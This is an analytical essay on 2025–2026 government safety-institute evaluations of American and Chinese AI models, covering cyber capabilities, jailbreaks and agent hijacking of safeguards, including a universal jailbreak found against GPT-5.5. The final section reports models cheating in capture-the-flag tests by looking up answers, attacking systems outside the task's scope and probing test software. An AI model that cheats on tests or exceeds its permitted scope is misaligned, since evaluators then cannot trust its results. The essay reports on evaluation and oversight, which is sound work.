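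There is a better argument for discretion about safeguards in general. Anthropic gave government testers live scores from its classifiers and the detailed rules behind them, and a full report on how the testers used these could teach attackers to get past the safeguards. Companies might also stop sharing such material if they expected it to be made public. This justifies leaving out methods and technical details, but it does not explain why UK AISI could not publish its own one-paragraph judgment of how well OpenAI's safeguards held up at the end.

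Companies do publish bad news themselves. OpenAI voluntarily revealed that a government team could break into a user's session about half the time, and Anthropic published a British figure that raised doubts about its own safety tests. The bias is more in the emphasis. Both September posts present each flaw as a step towards a safer product, and they give much more detail about what the companies repaired than about how exposed people had been beforehand.

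The bigger problem is that a company can leave findings out. Readers of a system card may not be able to tell whether an institute found something else, or whether it tested the model at all. UK AISI has published its own reports on some models in 2026, so readers can compare the two accounts of those models. When the developer's account is the only one, outsiders can't check whether its emphasis matches the institute's.

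## US reports on Chinese models, 2025–2026

CAISI let OpenAI and Anthropic describe its work with them, but it wrote its own reports on Chinese models. On 30 September 2025, five days after its brief notice about the two American companies, it published test results for three models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek. By the end of July 2026 it had also reported on DeepSeek V4 Pro, GLM-5.2 from the Beijing company Z.ai, and two Kimi models from Moonshot AI. CAISI has announced no agreement with any of these companies. It mostly didn't need one, because their models are open-weight, meaning anyone can download the weights (the numbers that training produces) and run the model.

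### DeepSeek R1, R1-0528 and V3.1

NIST put the main finding in the title of its press release for the first report, *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*. It presented the report as a response to President Trump's AI Action Plan, which had directed CAISI to publish evaluations of advanced Chinese models. CAISI compared three DeepSeek models with OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and open-weight gpt-oss, and with Anthropic's Opus 4. It used 19 benchmarks, including public ones and private ones it had built with universities and other federal agencies.

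| Test | DeepSeek | American comparison models |
|---|---|---|
| Software engineering and cyber tasks | V3.1 was the best DeepSeek model | The best model solved over 20% more tasks |
| Agent hijacking | R1-0528 was 12 times more likely to follow malicious instructions | Rates not given in the release |
| Overtly malicious requests with a common jailbreak | R1-0528 responded to 94% | 8% |
| Misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives | V3.1 agreed with 5% in English and 12% in Chinese | 2–3% |
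| Cost of similar performance on 13 benchmarks | V3.1 | One model cost 35% less on average |

The narrative figures come from TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*. According to iHLS, the test had 190 questions on Chinese history and politics. According to NIST's summary, DeepSeek's models echoed four times as many such narratives as the American models. This is fair for the answers in Chinese, but in English the gap was only two or three percentage points.

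The hijacking result has a similar weakness. NIST's release gave only the ratio, and a ratio of 12 could mean 12% against 1% or 60% against 5%. The missing details matter because, in the earlier hijacking tests on the upgraded Sonnet, the success rate depended heavily on whether testers designed attacks for the model.

Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025) identifies the cheaper American model as GPT-5 mini. MeriTalk, a news site covering government technology, reported that DeepSeek's models cost 35% more. If GPT-5 mini instead cost 35% less, DeepSeek's model cost about 54% more.

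Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's statement in the release departs further from the tone of 2024 than the results do. He said that "American AI dominates, with DeepSeek trailing far behind", and that relying on foreign AI is "dangerous and shortsighted". The full report, however, has the usual disclaimer. MeriTalk quotes CAISI as writing that including a model "does not imply recommendation or endorsement", and that CAISI does not assert the models' "superiority over any other model". CAISI also called the results preliminary and acknowledged "methodological limitations".

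NIST's wording on safeguards is also harsher than in the 2024 reports. The institutes' report on the upgraded Sonnet added that other companies' models were vulnerable too. NIST made no such allowance for DeepSeek, whose models it called "far more susceptible" than American ones. This is defensible, since CAISI had run the same kind of test on American models and found a gap of 94% for DeepSeek to 8% for the American models. The Sonnet report did not test the safeguards of rival models, so the institutes had no measured gap to describe.

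But the 8% figure is weak evidence of how well American safeguards resist a skilled attacker, because it measures resistance to a common technique that American companies had good reason to train against. A customer who read only the release might conclude that these companies had largely solved jailbreaking.

### DeepSeek V4 Pro

CAISI tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 and published the results on 1 May as *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro*. The main finding is that the model lagged behind the leading American models by about eight months. The page has no statement from a minister.

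CAISI estimated the lag using item response theory, a method borrowed from exam design. Each model has an ability, θ, and each task has a difficulty, δ. The probability that the model solves the task is σ(θ − δ), where σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. If ability and difficulty are equal, the probability is one half. CAISI fitted these values to the results of 35 models on 16 benchmarks and converted them to a scale like the Elo ratings in chess, on which 200 extra points roughly triple the odds of solving a task.

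V4 Pro scored 800, Opus 4.6 scored 999 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1260. The 460-point gap between V4 Pro and GPT-5.5 means GPT-5.5 would solve about 93% of the tasks that V4 Pro had a 50% chance of solving. CAISI found V4 Pro about as capable as GPT-5, which OpenAI had released about eight months earlier.

DeepSeek's technical report gives a different impression. By DeepSeek's own data, V4 Pro was about level with Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were then about two months old. CAISI contradicted this openly in its key findings, and put DeepSeek's chosen benchmarks next to its own in a chart. Three tests account for most of the disagreement:

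| Test | V4 Pro | Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-2, abstract puzzles, partly private | 46% | 63% | 79% |
| PortBench, rewriting software in another language, private | 44% | 60% | 78% |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond, hacking challenges | 32% (estimated from a subset) | 46% | 71% |

V4 Pro beat Opus 4.6 on four of the other six benchmarks, including all three in mathematics. CAISI weighted five subject areas equally, and ARC-AGI-2 was the only abstract-reasoning test among the nine it listed, so it probably counted as much as all the mathematics tests combined. The weighting is defensible, but another reasonable weighting would have produced a different number of months.

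Reversing the 2025 finding on cost, CAISI found V4 Pro cheaper than GPT-5.4 mini on five of seven benchmarks, with a range from 53% less expensive to 41% more. It reported the finding in a section heading as well as in the key findings. An agency bent on making American products look good could have left out the cost comparison.

### GLM-5.2

Z.ai released GLM-5.2 on 16 June 2026. According to CAISI (2026), staff completed the assessment on 8 July, and NIST published it on 17 July, 31 days after the model's release. The 21-page document has 8 July on its cover but gives Z.ai's stock-market value "as of July 17", so someone updated it on the day of publication.

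The safeguard findings in CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) are more detailed than anything in the 2025 release, and less one-sided:

- **Malicious cyber requests.** CAISI wrote 30 requests with an openly harmful purpose. GLM-5.2 refused most of them, even with the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks.
- **Exploit development.** An exploit is code that takes advantage of a software flaw. CAISI set the model 10 such tasks without an openly malicious framing, and it never refused.
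- **Biology.** GLM-5.2 answered sensitive questions less often than other Chinese models but much more often than American ones, and in more detail. The test did not measure whether the answers were correct.
- **Agent hijacking.** No publicly available attack succeeded. An automated search for new attacks had a harder time with GLM-5.2 than with other open-weight models, and an easier time than with the American closed ones.

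CAISI described the results overall as "mixed" and often qualified its judgments with "probably" and "potentially". It also warned that an open-weight model's safeguards offer limited protection, because people who run their own copy can remove the model's tendency to refuse. The document's caution resembles that of the 2024 joint reports, but neither it nor CAISI's page on V4 Pro has a disclaimer about endorsement.

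Each section of CAISI's assessment of GLM-5.2 has a space for the developer's published results, and CAISI can comment on them. The 2024 joint reports on Sonnet and o1 had nothing similar. Z.ai had claimed that GLM-5.2's coding ability lay roughly between that of Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8. CAISI commented that GLM-5.2 was probably the strongest open-weight model for coding, but that it scored significantly below the older Opus 4.6 on CAISI's private software test.

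Z.ai had published no results of its own on cyber, agent security or safeguards, so CAISI had only a capability claim to correct.

CAISI does not mention showing its findings to DeepSeek or Z.ai before publication in any of its published accounts, whereas the two 2024 reports mention doing so for Anthropic and OpenAI. CAISI lists only its own tests and Z.ai's public results as sources for the GLM-5.2 assessment, which suggests that Z.ai had no part in it.

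### Scores for American models

To show that Chinese models were behind, CAISI had to print scores for American ones. The fullest set for the models of 2025 is in its evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking, which it published on 12 December 2025, 36 days after Moonshot released the model. These are some of the percentages from CAISI's table:

| Benchmark | GPT-5 | Opus 4 | gpt-oss | DeepSeek V3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
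| CVE-Bench (cyber) | 65.6 | 66.7 | 42.2 | 36.7 |
| Cybench (cyber) | 73.5 | 46.9 | 49.5 | 40.0 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (software) | 63.0 | 66.7 | 42.6 | 54.8 |
| MMLU-Pro (knowledge) | 89.8 | 90.2 | 85.5 | 89.0 |
| MMMLU (knowledge, many languages) | 87.7 | 83.8 | 77.7 | 82.2 |
| GPQA (science) | 86.9 | 78.8 | 71.2 | 79.3 |
| SMT 2025 (mathematics) | 91.8 | 82.2 | 82.3 | 86.2 |
| OTIS-AIME 2025 (mathematics) | 91.9 | 66.7 | 72.9 | 77.6 |

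GPT-5 beat DeepSeek V3.1 on all eight comparisons, while Opus 4 lost to it on three and gpt-oss lost on six. "American AI dominates" therefore describes GPT-5 reasonably well but is a poor description of gpt-oss, the American model most like DeepSeek's in how people can use it. CAISI did not comment on this difference. In its written findings, it mentioned gpt-oss only to note that people had downloaded it far more often than Kimi K2 Thinking.

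CAISI published less detail on American safeguard scores. The 8% figure from 2025 is an average over "U.S. reference models", so it doesn't show any one company's result, and NIST used it only to show how much worse DeepSeek did. In the GLM-5.2 assessment, charts show safeguard results for the named American models, but the written findings describe those models as a group that did better. The appendix table of exact figures covers only capabilities.

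CAISI's table comparing GLM-5.2 with American models includes scores that would be alarming if read as risks. ExploitBench, a public test from Carnegie Mellon University, measures how far a model gets in turning known flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine into working attacks. Anthropic's Mythos Preview scored 57.2%, GPT-5.5 40.7%, Opus 4.8 38.1% and GLM-5.2 21.4%. CAISI described the Chinese model as "significantly less capable", treating the American models' greater skill at attacking software as a lead. It tested the American models with their system-level safeguards, such as separate filters, switched off, and noted that the public versions have them on.

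The American partners presumably at least supplied special versions of their models for this report about a Chinese competitor, because ordinary customers can't switch those filters off. CAISI did not say whether the partners also saw their scores in advance.

The most awkward finding about a named American model appears in another NIST post, on reading test transcripts. On Cybench, GPT-5 found a challenge's answer on the internet three times instead of solving the challenge, and OpenAI's o3 did so once. NIST found no such cases among the other models, which included DeepSeek's R1 and R1-0528. It described the GPT-5 and o3 cases as "unintended solutions", a neutral phrase that treats them as a fault in the test. That is mostly right, since the testers had given the models internet access.

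On 23 July 2026, seven days after Moonshot released Kimi K3, UK AISI and CAISI published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). The institutes named GLM-5.2 as a comparison model but no longer named the American models, grouping them as "the most cyber-capable U.S. models". Kimi K3 scored 32.2% on ExploitBench, against an average of 76.2% for what Shen (2026), in *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*, called the "unnamed US models". In a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average and the American group reached 28.5.

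UK AISI and CAISI gave no reason for withholding the names, although CAISI had named American models alongside their ExploitBench scores six days earlier. The 76.2% average is well above Mythos Preview's 57.2%, so the group probably included newer and stronger models. GLM-5.2's score also rose, from 21.4% to about 24%, so the testers may have changed their settings too. After Kimi K3 fully succeeded in one of ten attempts, the institutes called it capable of attacking "small, weakly defended and vulnerable enterprise systems" on its own. They reported in the same passage that the best American models, again unnamed, had succeeded in six and seven of ten attempts.

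Both July reports appeared after the June 2026 order to stop publishing, which evidently left room for reports on Chinese models.

### Objections to the method

Hartford is probably the harshest critic of the 2025 report, which he calls a "political hit piece" in *The Demonization of DeepSeek*. He develops open models with the usual refusals removed, so he has an interest in the matter. His main technical complaint is that CAISI used private benchmarks, which outsiders cannot check. He also objects that CAISI compared DeepSeek with too few open models, tested for Chinese bias but not American bias, and confused the risks of DeepSeek's app, which sends data to China, with those of a downloaded copy, which does not.

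Private benchmarks are easier to defend than he suggests. If the questions are public, a model may have seen the answers in training, and its developer can tune it to them. That would explain why V4 Pro looked strongest on public tests and weakest on less exposed ones, though it may simply have been worse at those kinds of task. CAISI wrote that it had committed to its set of benchmarks beforehand and had reproduced DeepSeek's own GPQA score to rule out a faulty set-up. It did not point to a public record of the commitment, so readers have to trust CAISI on that. Letting a university or a foreign institute run PortBench would answer the objection better than CAISI's assurance.

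Hartford is partly wrong about the choice of comparison models. CAISI did include an open-weight American model, gpt-oss, and the comparison he wanted with GPT-3, a 2020 model, would not help anyone choosing a model in 2025. But he also claims that gpt-oss is very easy to jailbreak. If he is right, a separate safeguard score for it would have shown how much of the gap was due to open weights and how much was specific to DeepSeek. MeriTalk noted that CAISI also left out xAI's Grok, which had already produced misinformation and hateful language.

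Hartford writes that CAISI gave no method for its cost figures, but according to Daily Security Review's *NIST Flags DeepSeek Adoption Over Security, Censorship and Cost Concerns*, the full report explains why CAISI compared DeepSeek V3.1 with a smaller American model and describes the limits of that comparison. The 2026 method is clearer still. CAISI excluded every American model that did significantly worse than V4 Pro on public benchmarks or cost significantly more per token, which left only GPT-5.4 mini.

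Of his points, CAISI has the weakest answer to the one about American bias. Its remit covers "malign foreign influence", which explains why it looked only for Chinese narratives, but the result is still not a general measure of political bias. NIST did not claim in the release that downloaded models send data to China, but Lutnick's blanket warning about foreign AI encouraged readers to think so.

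Safeguard comparisons between open and closed models have a flaw that Hartford does not discuss. CAISI ran the bare GLM-5.2 model on CAISI's own servers, but tested the American models as products with extra filters. CAISI conceded that tests through Z.ai's own service might give different results, "especially for security and safeguards evaluations". However, many people do run the bare model, and a criminal certainly could. The comparison is therefore fair for users and governments worried about misuse, but less fair as a judgment of how careful Z.ai is with its own service.

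Outsiders also dispute the size of the lag. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* presents CAISI's V4 Pro chart as evidence of a widening gap and contrasts it with an index from the company Artificial Analysis, in which the gap stays roughly constant. It adds that CAISI "likely has its own political agenda". In the text, though, CAISI wrote only that the American lead "tends" to be roughly eight months. UK AISI put the lag at about four months in some cases, according to Dagens PS's *Kinas AI-utvecklare knappar in*, a Swedish report that relies on the Financial Times. The two institutes' findings are closer than these figures suggest. By CAISI's own account, GLM-5.2 matched the cyber ability of Opus 4.6, released about four months earlier, and the general ability of GPT-5.2, released about six months earlier.

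### How much open weights explain

The innocent explanation for CAISI's frankness about Chinese models is that it didn't depend on their developers for access. For the GLM-5.2 tests, it downloaded the weights from Hugging Face, a website for sharing models, and ran them on its own servers. It needed no permission, received no trade secrets and had no contract that could delay a report. Advance warning is also less useful for an open-weight model, because the developer can't fix copies that people have already downloaded. By contrast, OpenAI could fix the flaws CAISI found in ChatGPT Agent for everyone within a day.

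Open weights explain much about these reports, including why there is no sign that the developers saw the findings first. They do not explain why CAISI chose Chinese models, because anyone can test a model that is already on sale, whether or not its weights are public. UK AISI did this with five models in its first published tests, and the two institutes published on Kimi K3 four days before the deadline Moonshot had set for releasing its weights. The AI Action Plan explains the choice better, because it directs CAISI to publish evaluations of Chinese models in particular.

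The triumphant tone of September 2025 came from the Commerce Secretary and the press release around the first report. Open weights, which let CAISI test a model without the developer's agreement, don't explain it. CAISI still had no agreement with DeepSeek in May 2026 or with Z.ai in July, yet its later reports are dry and sometimes complimentary.

The clearest comparison would be with an American open-weight model such as OpenAI's gpt-oss. CAISI could have examined its safeguards the same way it examined those of GLM-5.2, without asking OpenAI for anything. CAISI had already benchmarked gpt-oss but does not appear to have published a report on it.

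## UK cyber reports on Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, 2026

While CAISI was writing its reports on Chinese models, UK AISI published separate cyber reports on two of the most capable American ones, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Each report appeared in April 2026 with the model's name in its title. In a third post, on 13 May, UK AISI used the two models to estimate how quickly AI systems were getting better at hacking.

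UK AISI had already published on named models without an American co-author. In November 2025, it posted about its alignment tests of Claude Opus 4.1, Sonnet 4.5 and a pre-release version of Opus 4.5. In those tests it looked for models acting against people's wishes, whereas the 2026 reports measured how much damage a model could do when told to attack.

### The simulated network attack

The main test was a cyber range (a practice network with deliberate weaknesses) that UK AISI called "The Last Ones". It simulates a 32-step attack on a company, from first exploring the network to taking it over completely. UK AISI estimated that a person would need about 20 hours to finish it.

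A range is harder than the capture-the-flag challenges in UK AISI's earlier reports because its steps depend on one another. A model that succeeded at each step 95% of the time and could not retry would finish all 32 steps in only about 19% of attempts (0.95³²). Models can retry failed steps, which improves their chances, but they still have to keep track of a long plan and recover from mistakes.

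According to UK AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the range, in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed an average of 22 of the 32 steps, while the next best model, Anthropic's Opus 4.6, averaged 16. With only ten attempts, Mythos Preview's true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 7% to 65%. The average number of steps is probably the better way to compare the models, since it also counts progress made in failed attempts.

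UK AISI had described the range and tested seven other models on it before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, so it did not design the test around the new model.

Mythos Preview also solved 73% of expert-level capture-the-flag challenges, which no model could solve before April 2025. It stood out less on easier challenges. According to The Decoder's *Claude Mythos can autonomously compromise weakly defended enterprise networks end-to-end*, it scored about 95% at the "technical non-expert" level and 85% at apprentice level, placing it in a leading group with GPT-5.4, GPT-5.3-Codex and Opus 4.6.

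UK AISI stated two main limits on the range result. Each attempt was capped at 100 million tokens, the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes. Mythos Preview was still improving when it reached the cap, so a better-funded attacker might get further. But the simulated network had no active defenders or defensive software, and the test did not penalize the model for actions that would have set off alarms. UK AISI concluded that it could not "say for sure" whether the model could attack well-defended systems.

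UK AISI concluded that the model could at least attack "small, weakly defended and vulnerable enterprise systems" on its own once given network access. Three months later, UK AISI and CAISI used the same phrase for Kimi K3, so UK AISI, at least, did not reserve its stronger wording for Chinese models.

UK AISI also reported that Mythos Preview could not complete a second range, "Cooling Tower", which simulates an attack on industrial control equipment. It warned against drawing strong conclusions from this, because the model got stuck in the range's ordinary office network and never reached the industrial part.

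### GPT-5.5 and its three scores

OpenAI released GPT-5.5 on 23 April, 16 days after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. UK AISI reported that it was among the strongest models it had tested and the second to finish The Last Ones. The number of times it finished depends on the document:

| Model and source | The Last Ones, completed | Cooling Tower, completed |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6, April post | Never (16 steps on average) | Never |
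| Mythos Preview, April post | 3 of 10 (22 steps on average) | Never |
| GPT-5.5, OpenAI's system card | 1 of 10 | Never |
| GPT-5.5, UK AISI's own report | 2 of 10 | Never |
| GPT-5.5, May post | 3 of 10 | Never |
| Mythos Preview, newer version, May post | 6 of 10 | 3 of 10 |

Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* gives the middle figure. UK AISI did not explain in May why the score had risen. It may have run more attempts, regraded the old ones or tested a later version of the model. None of these would be sinister, and a difference of one success in ten means little statistically. But a reader who relied only on the system card would have thought GPT-5.5 a third as successful as the best model UK AISI had tested, although its May score equals Mythos Preview's April score.

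OpenAI gave fuller figures for the separate hacking challenges. With five tries at each expert-level challenge, GPT-5.5 solved 90.5% (±12.9 points) and GPT-5.4 solved 71.4% (±19.8). Those percentages would be consistent with a set of 21 challenges, of which GPT-5.5 solved 19 and GPT-5.4 solved 15. On a single try, GPT-5.5 scored 66.7%, the second-highest result of any model UK AISI had tested. The institute judged GPT-5.5 the strongest model overall on these challenges, but within the margin of error, and the five-try ranges for the two models overlap considerably.

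### Timing and the developers' part

UK AISI published its April reports faster than the 2024 joint reports, which came out 28 and 13 days after the models' release. The Mythos report was out by 14 April, when Willison (2026), a software developer and blogger, linked to a discussion of it. That was at most seven days after Anthropic announced the model on 7 April, counting from the announcement because Anthropic never put the model on general sale. Willison linked to the GPT-5.5 report on 30 April, seven days after that model's release. Shah (2026), in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*, dates the May post to Wednesday 13 May, 36 days after the Mythos announcement and 20 days after the release of GPT-5.5.

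The companies published first. OpenAI's system card included UK AISI's capability and safeguard results on release day, so OpenAI had seen them before the public did. The company also said that UK AISI had tested a version representative of the one OpenAI launched, and another version that refused fewer requests.

In its system card of 7 April, Anthropic described an outside test of an "early snapshot" of Mythos Preview. The model was the first to finish a simulated attack on a corporate network, but it failed on a range simulating industrial technology. Anthropic did not name the tester, though it said elsewhere in the card that government organisations had tested the model for cyber risks. The results match UK AISI's findings so closely that UK AISI must have been the tester.

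Anthropic's version differs from UK AISI's in small ways that affect the meaning. Anthropic wrote that the simulated attack would take an expert "over 10 hours", while UK AISI estimated 20. Anthropic left out the success rate, so readers could not tell that the model had failed in seven of ten attempts. It also concluded that the model could carry out "end-to-end" attacks on small, weakly secured networks, but omitted UK AISI's condition that someone must first have gained access to the network. OpenAI kept that condition in its card and wrote that the result "may indicate" such an ability.

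Anthropic reported an unflattering result that is missing from UK AISI's post. In a harder escape test, the model found no new ways to break out of a properly configured, up-to-date sandbox (a sealed-off computing environment).

The two companies also described the kind of network at risk in almost identical language, with the same three examples of weak security in brackets. Anthropic's card uses the British spelling "defences". Two rivals are unlikely to have chosen this wording independently, so UK AISI probably supplied the text, as it did for the Sonnet 4.5 card. If so, the release-day accounts are closer to the institute's own words than they look.

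There is no evidence that either company commented on UK AISI's reports or could have blocked them. UK AISI's April post did not mention sharing findings with Anthropic, although both of its joint reports with US AISI had included such a sentence. Anthropic must still have known the findings, because it published them before the institute did. Only the May post described the work as "pre-deployment testing".

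The US government's CAISI also tested GPT-5.5 before release, but its findings appear only in OpenAI's system card, while the British findings were published by both OpenAI and the British government. CAISI's findings sound calmer than the British ones. Its experts saw a "marginal increase" over GPT-5.3-Codex in tasks such as finding flaws and choosing targets, though the model beat earlier GPT models on hacking challenges. CAISI also found no broad increase in biological abilities relevant to national security, compared with a version of GPT-5 without refusals.

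### The May post on the pace of progress

UK AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* measures capability as a time horizon, the length of hacking task beyond which a model's estimated success rate falls below 80%. A task's length is the time a human expert would need to complete it. Claude Sonnet 4.5's estimated time horizon was 16 minutes.

The institute fitted an exponential curve to the horizons of the best models at each date to estimate how long a doubling took. Its estimate was eight months in November 2025 and 4.7 months by February 2026, counting from late 2024. The shorter doubling time means that a horizon grows almost sixfold in a year instead of almost threefold. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded both curves by a wide margin. UK AISI said it was unclear whether they marked a new, faster trend or a one-off jump.

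The estimate has several weak points, and UK AISI listed most of them. It had timed human experts on just over a third of the tasks and relied on experts' guesses for the rest. Only six tasks were eight hours or longer. Mythos Preview solved all six every time, and GPT-5.5 solved five of them every time, so the tests could no longer measure how much further the two models could go. UK AISI also limited each attempt to 2.5 million tokens, a fortieth of the budget on the range, because without the cap the models succeeded so often that it could not calculate a horizon.

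The pre-Mythos estimate of the doubling time stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months whichever single model was left out, which suggests that the trend did not depend on one lucky result. METR's separate figures for software tasks implied a doubling time of 4.2 months. This partly supports the estimate, although software and hacking tasks overlap, and so do the models.

The post also reports the strongest result for any model in this series. UK AISI had received a newer version of Mythos Preview, which finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10. The Last Ones result is weak evidence of improvement over the earlier version, which had succeeded three times. If the two versions were equally good, a gap at least that large would occur by chance more than a third of the time. Finishing Cooling Tower is better evidence, since no model, including the earlier version, had done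 so before.

According to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*, Anthropic rolled the newer version out to its partners too. UK AISI concluded that a model's abilities can jump without a new release. A system card written for launch can't record such a jump unless the company revises it, so an institute with continuing access is well placed to report it.

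### Whom the findings helped

A government finding that a model is dangerous can be good publicity for its maker. Anthropic had said that the "large increase in capabilities" led it to withhold Mythos Preview from general release and offer it to selected organisations for defensive work through Project Glasswing. An outsider could have suspected that this was marketing, and Anthropic would have looked foolish or dishonest if UK AISI had found an ordinary model. Willison instead wrote that the institute's independent analysis "backs up Anthropic's claims".

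UK AISI confirmed some of Anthropic's claims, including that Mythos Preview was better at long attacks than any other model it had tested and could find and exploit weaknesses by itself in a controlled setting. But its published tests did not examine Anthropic's most striking claim, that the model had discovered thousands of previously unknown flaws in real software. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Security Institute Advocates Security Best Practices After Mythos Test* summarised this claim and said that some of the flaws were decades old. UK AISI's ranges contain weaknesses that testers put there, and it listed work on real-world systems among its future plans.

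The institute also used more measured language than Anthropic. Anthropic called Mythos Preview a "step-change" in finding and exploiting flaws, while UK AISI called it "a step up" at a time when hacking ability "was already rapidly improving". Journalists could cite this wording to support either side. Quinn, in *Is Mythos as Dangerous as Anthropic Claims?*, stressed that UK AISI had been unable to determine whether the model could attack well-defended systems, and wrote that the jury was still out. That is accurate, but the tests could not have settled the matter because the range had no defenses to overcome.

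The GPT-5.5 report weakened Anthropic's account more than any caveat did. Within about three weeks of the announcement, UK AISI had found a second model in the same class, and anyone could buy it. The security writer Bruce Schneier made the same point in *OpenAI’s GPT-5.5 is as Good as Mythos at Finding Security Vulnerabilities* (2026). UK AISI inferred that the gains were not confined to one company's models. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* adds the explanation that hacking ability is increasingly a by-product of general improvement in programming and working independently.

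According to Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped*, some sceptics argued that GPT-5.5 had matched Mythos Preview on many cyber benchmarks and had launched without causing a catastrophe. This is a decent argument against panic but a poor one against Anthropic's decision to restrict access, because the two companies controlled similar abilities in different ways. OpenAI sold GPT-5.5 with filters that blocked risky cyber requests from ordinary users, and offered looser versions only to people it had verified. Anthropic monitored its partners' use of Mythos Preview but did not block it, because it wanted them to do offensive-looking work to defend their own systems.

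OpenAI had a different reason to welcome the report, which put GPT-5.5, a product on general sale, level with Claude Mythos Preview, which a rival considered too risky to sell. The report also did not affect OpenAI's own risk rating of GPT-5.5, which was "High" for cyber but below "Critical", a level reserved for models that can attack hardened targets. UK AISI's ranges were undefended, so they could support a rating of at least "High" but could not test whether the model fell short of "Critical". For that, OpenAI relied mainly on its own experiments with widely used, well-protected software.

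UK AISI addressed its conclusions mainly to British organisations. It advised them to keep software updated, control access and keep proper logs, and pointed them to a government scheme on basic security. Its finding about token budgets was also useful to defenders. The commentator Drew Breunig, quoted by Willison, argued that if a model keeps finding weaknesses for as long as someone pays for tokens, a defender has to spend more on finding them than an attacker will.

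### GPT-5.5's safeguards

UK AISI's work on GPT-5.5 included a test of the model's safeguards against cyber misuse. According to the account OpenAI published on release day, the institute found a universal jailbreak that got the model to give forbidden help with every malicious cyber request OpenAI had supplied. The jailbreak also worked in longer sessions in which the model acts as an agent, and it took experts six hours to develop.

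OpenAI then changed the safeguards several times. UK AISI could not check whether the final set-up stopped the attack because of what OpenAI called "a configuration issue in the version provided". OpenAI did not say who caused the issue, but it was presumably whoever provided the version.

Six hours is not a trivial amount of time, but it is not long enough to be reassuring. It falls between the two figures UK AISI gave for biological safeguards in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* and is much closer to the longer one, though those figures were for a different subject and different defenses.

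UK AISI also reported the safeguard test in its own post, so the public did not depend on OpenAI for it. The finding was easy to miss in both places. UK AISI's one-line summary of the post mentioned only the model's abilities. OpenAI put the finding on page 42 of its system card, a page before the references, and followed it with a better result from other outside testers' attempts to break the cyber safeguards. OpenAI reported that the launch version blocked all the serious jailbreaks it had verified "from these campaigns". A hurried reader could take that to include UK AISI's attack, but OpenAI did not claim so, and it had said in the previous paragraph that the institute had been unable to verify the fix.

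The summary of OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) describes the safeguards as the company's "strongest set" to date. UK AISI's result does not settle that comparison, which would require the same test on an earlier model. OpenAI's own figures are mixed. On difficult examples drawn from real use, GPT-5.5 followed the company's cyber policy 92.8% of the time, down from 96.4% for GPT-5.4, but it did slightly better than GPT-5.4 on artificial examples. Those tests measured the model's own refusals without the filters around it, so the claim about the whole set of safeguards may still be true.

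OpenAI promised to keep working with UK AISI on safeguards. The institute's posts up to late October 2026 include no later test of whether the repaired version worked.

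## UK reports on cheating and unauthorised actions, 2026

From July 2026, UK AISI also published findings about models that broke the rules of its tests, naming the OpenAI and Anthropic models involved. These findings are more awkward for developers than the April cyber scores, because they would not want to advertise that a model ignores limits.

In April, UK AISI posted about whether recent models would sabotage AI safety research. By July, it was finding bad behaviour in tests it had designed to measure something else.

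### The cheating report of July 2026

UK AISI published *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* on 21 July. The institute counted an action as cheating if it was outside the task's scope or explicitly banned by the rules, and the model took it to reach its goal by a route the task "was not meant to, or should not, permit". The definition does not require intent to deceive, so a model that misunderstood the rules could also count as cheating.

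The tests were standard capture-the-flag exercises, in which the models had to hack within set limits to find a hidden flag. The testers did not prompt them to cheat. Common forms of cheating were searching the internet for a solution, attacking a system other than the target, and probing the test software in case it leaked the answer.

UK AISI showed the rates in a chart. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) gives them as percentages, with 475 runs for each model. The last column below is calculated from those percentages.

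| Model | Developer | Runs with an attempt to cheat | Approximate number of runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | OpenAI | 14.1% | 67 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 12.6% | 60 |
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | 11.4% | 54 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Anthropic | 9.1% | 43 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Anthropic | 7.8% | 37 |

With 475 runs, chance alone could move each rate by about three points either way, so the order of neighbouring models means little. The gap between the highest and lowest rates is too wide for chance to explain. All three OpenAI models had higher rates than both Anthropic models, but UK AISI did not comment on this. It wrote that cheating did not clearly rise or fall with capability and depended heavily on how a company trains its models. This places some responsibility on developers without singling one out.

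The true rates are probably higher than those reported. UK AISI used another language model to check each run for cheating, and it called the results lower bounds because this monitor may miss cases. The monitor normally reads a model's reasoning as well as its actions, but UK AISI lacked full access to the written reasoning of GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, so the monitor may have had less evidence for those two.

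The rates cover attempts to cheat, which Constantin's headline blurs. The Decoder's headline, *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*, is more accurate. UK AISI wrote that its staff review transcripts by hand for all its published capability tests and that, to the best of its knowledge, no model had cheated undetected in the results it reported. If so, cheating did not inflate the April scores of Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5.

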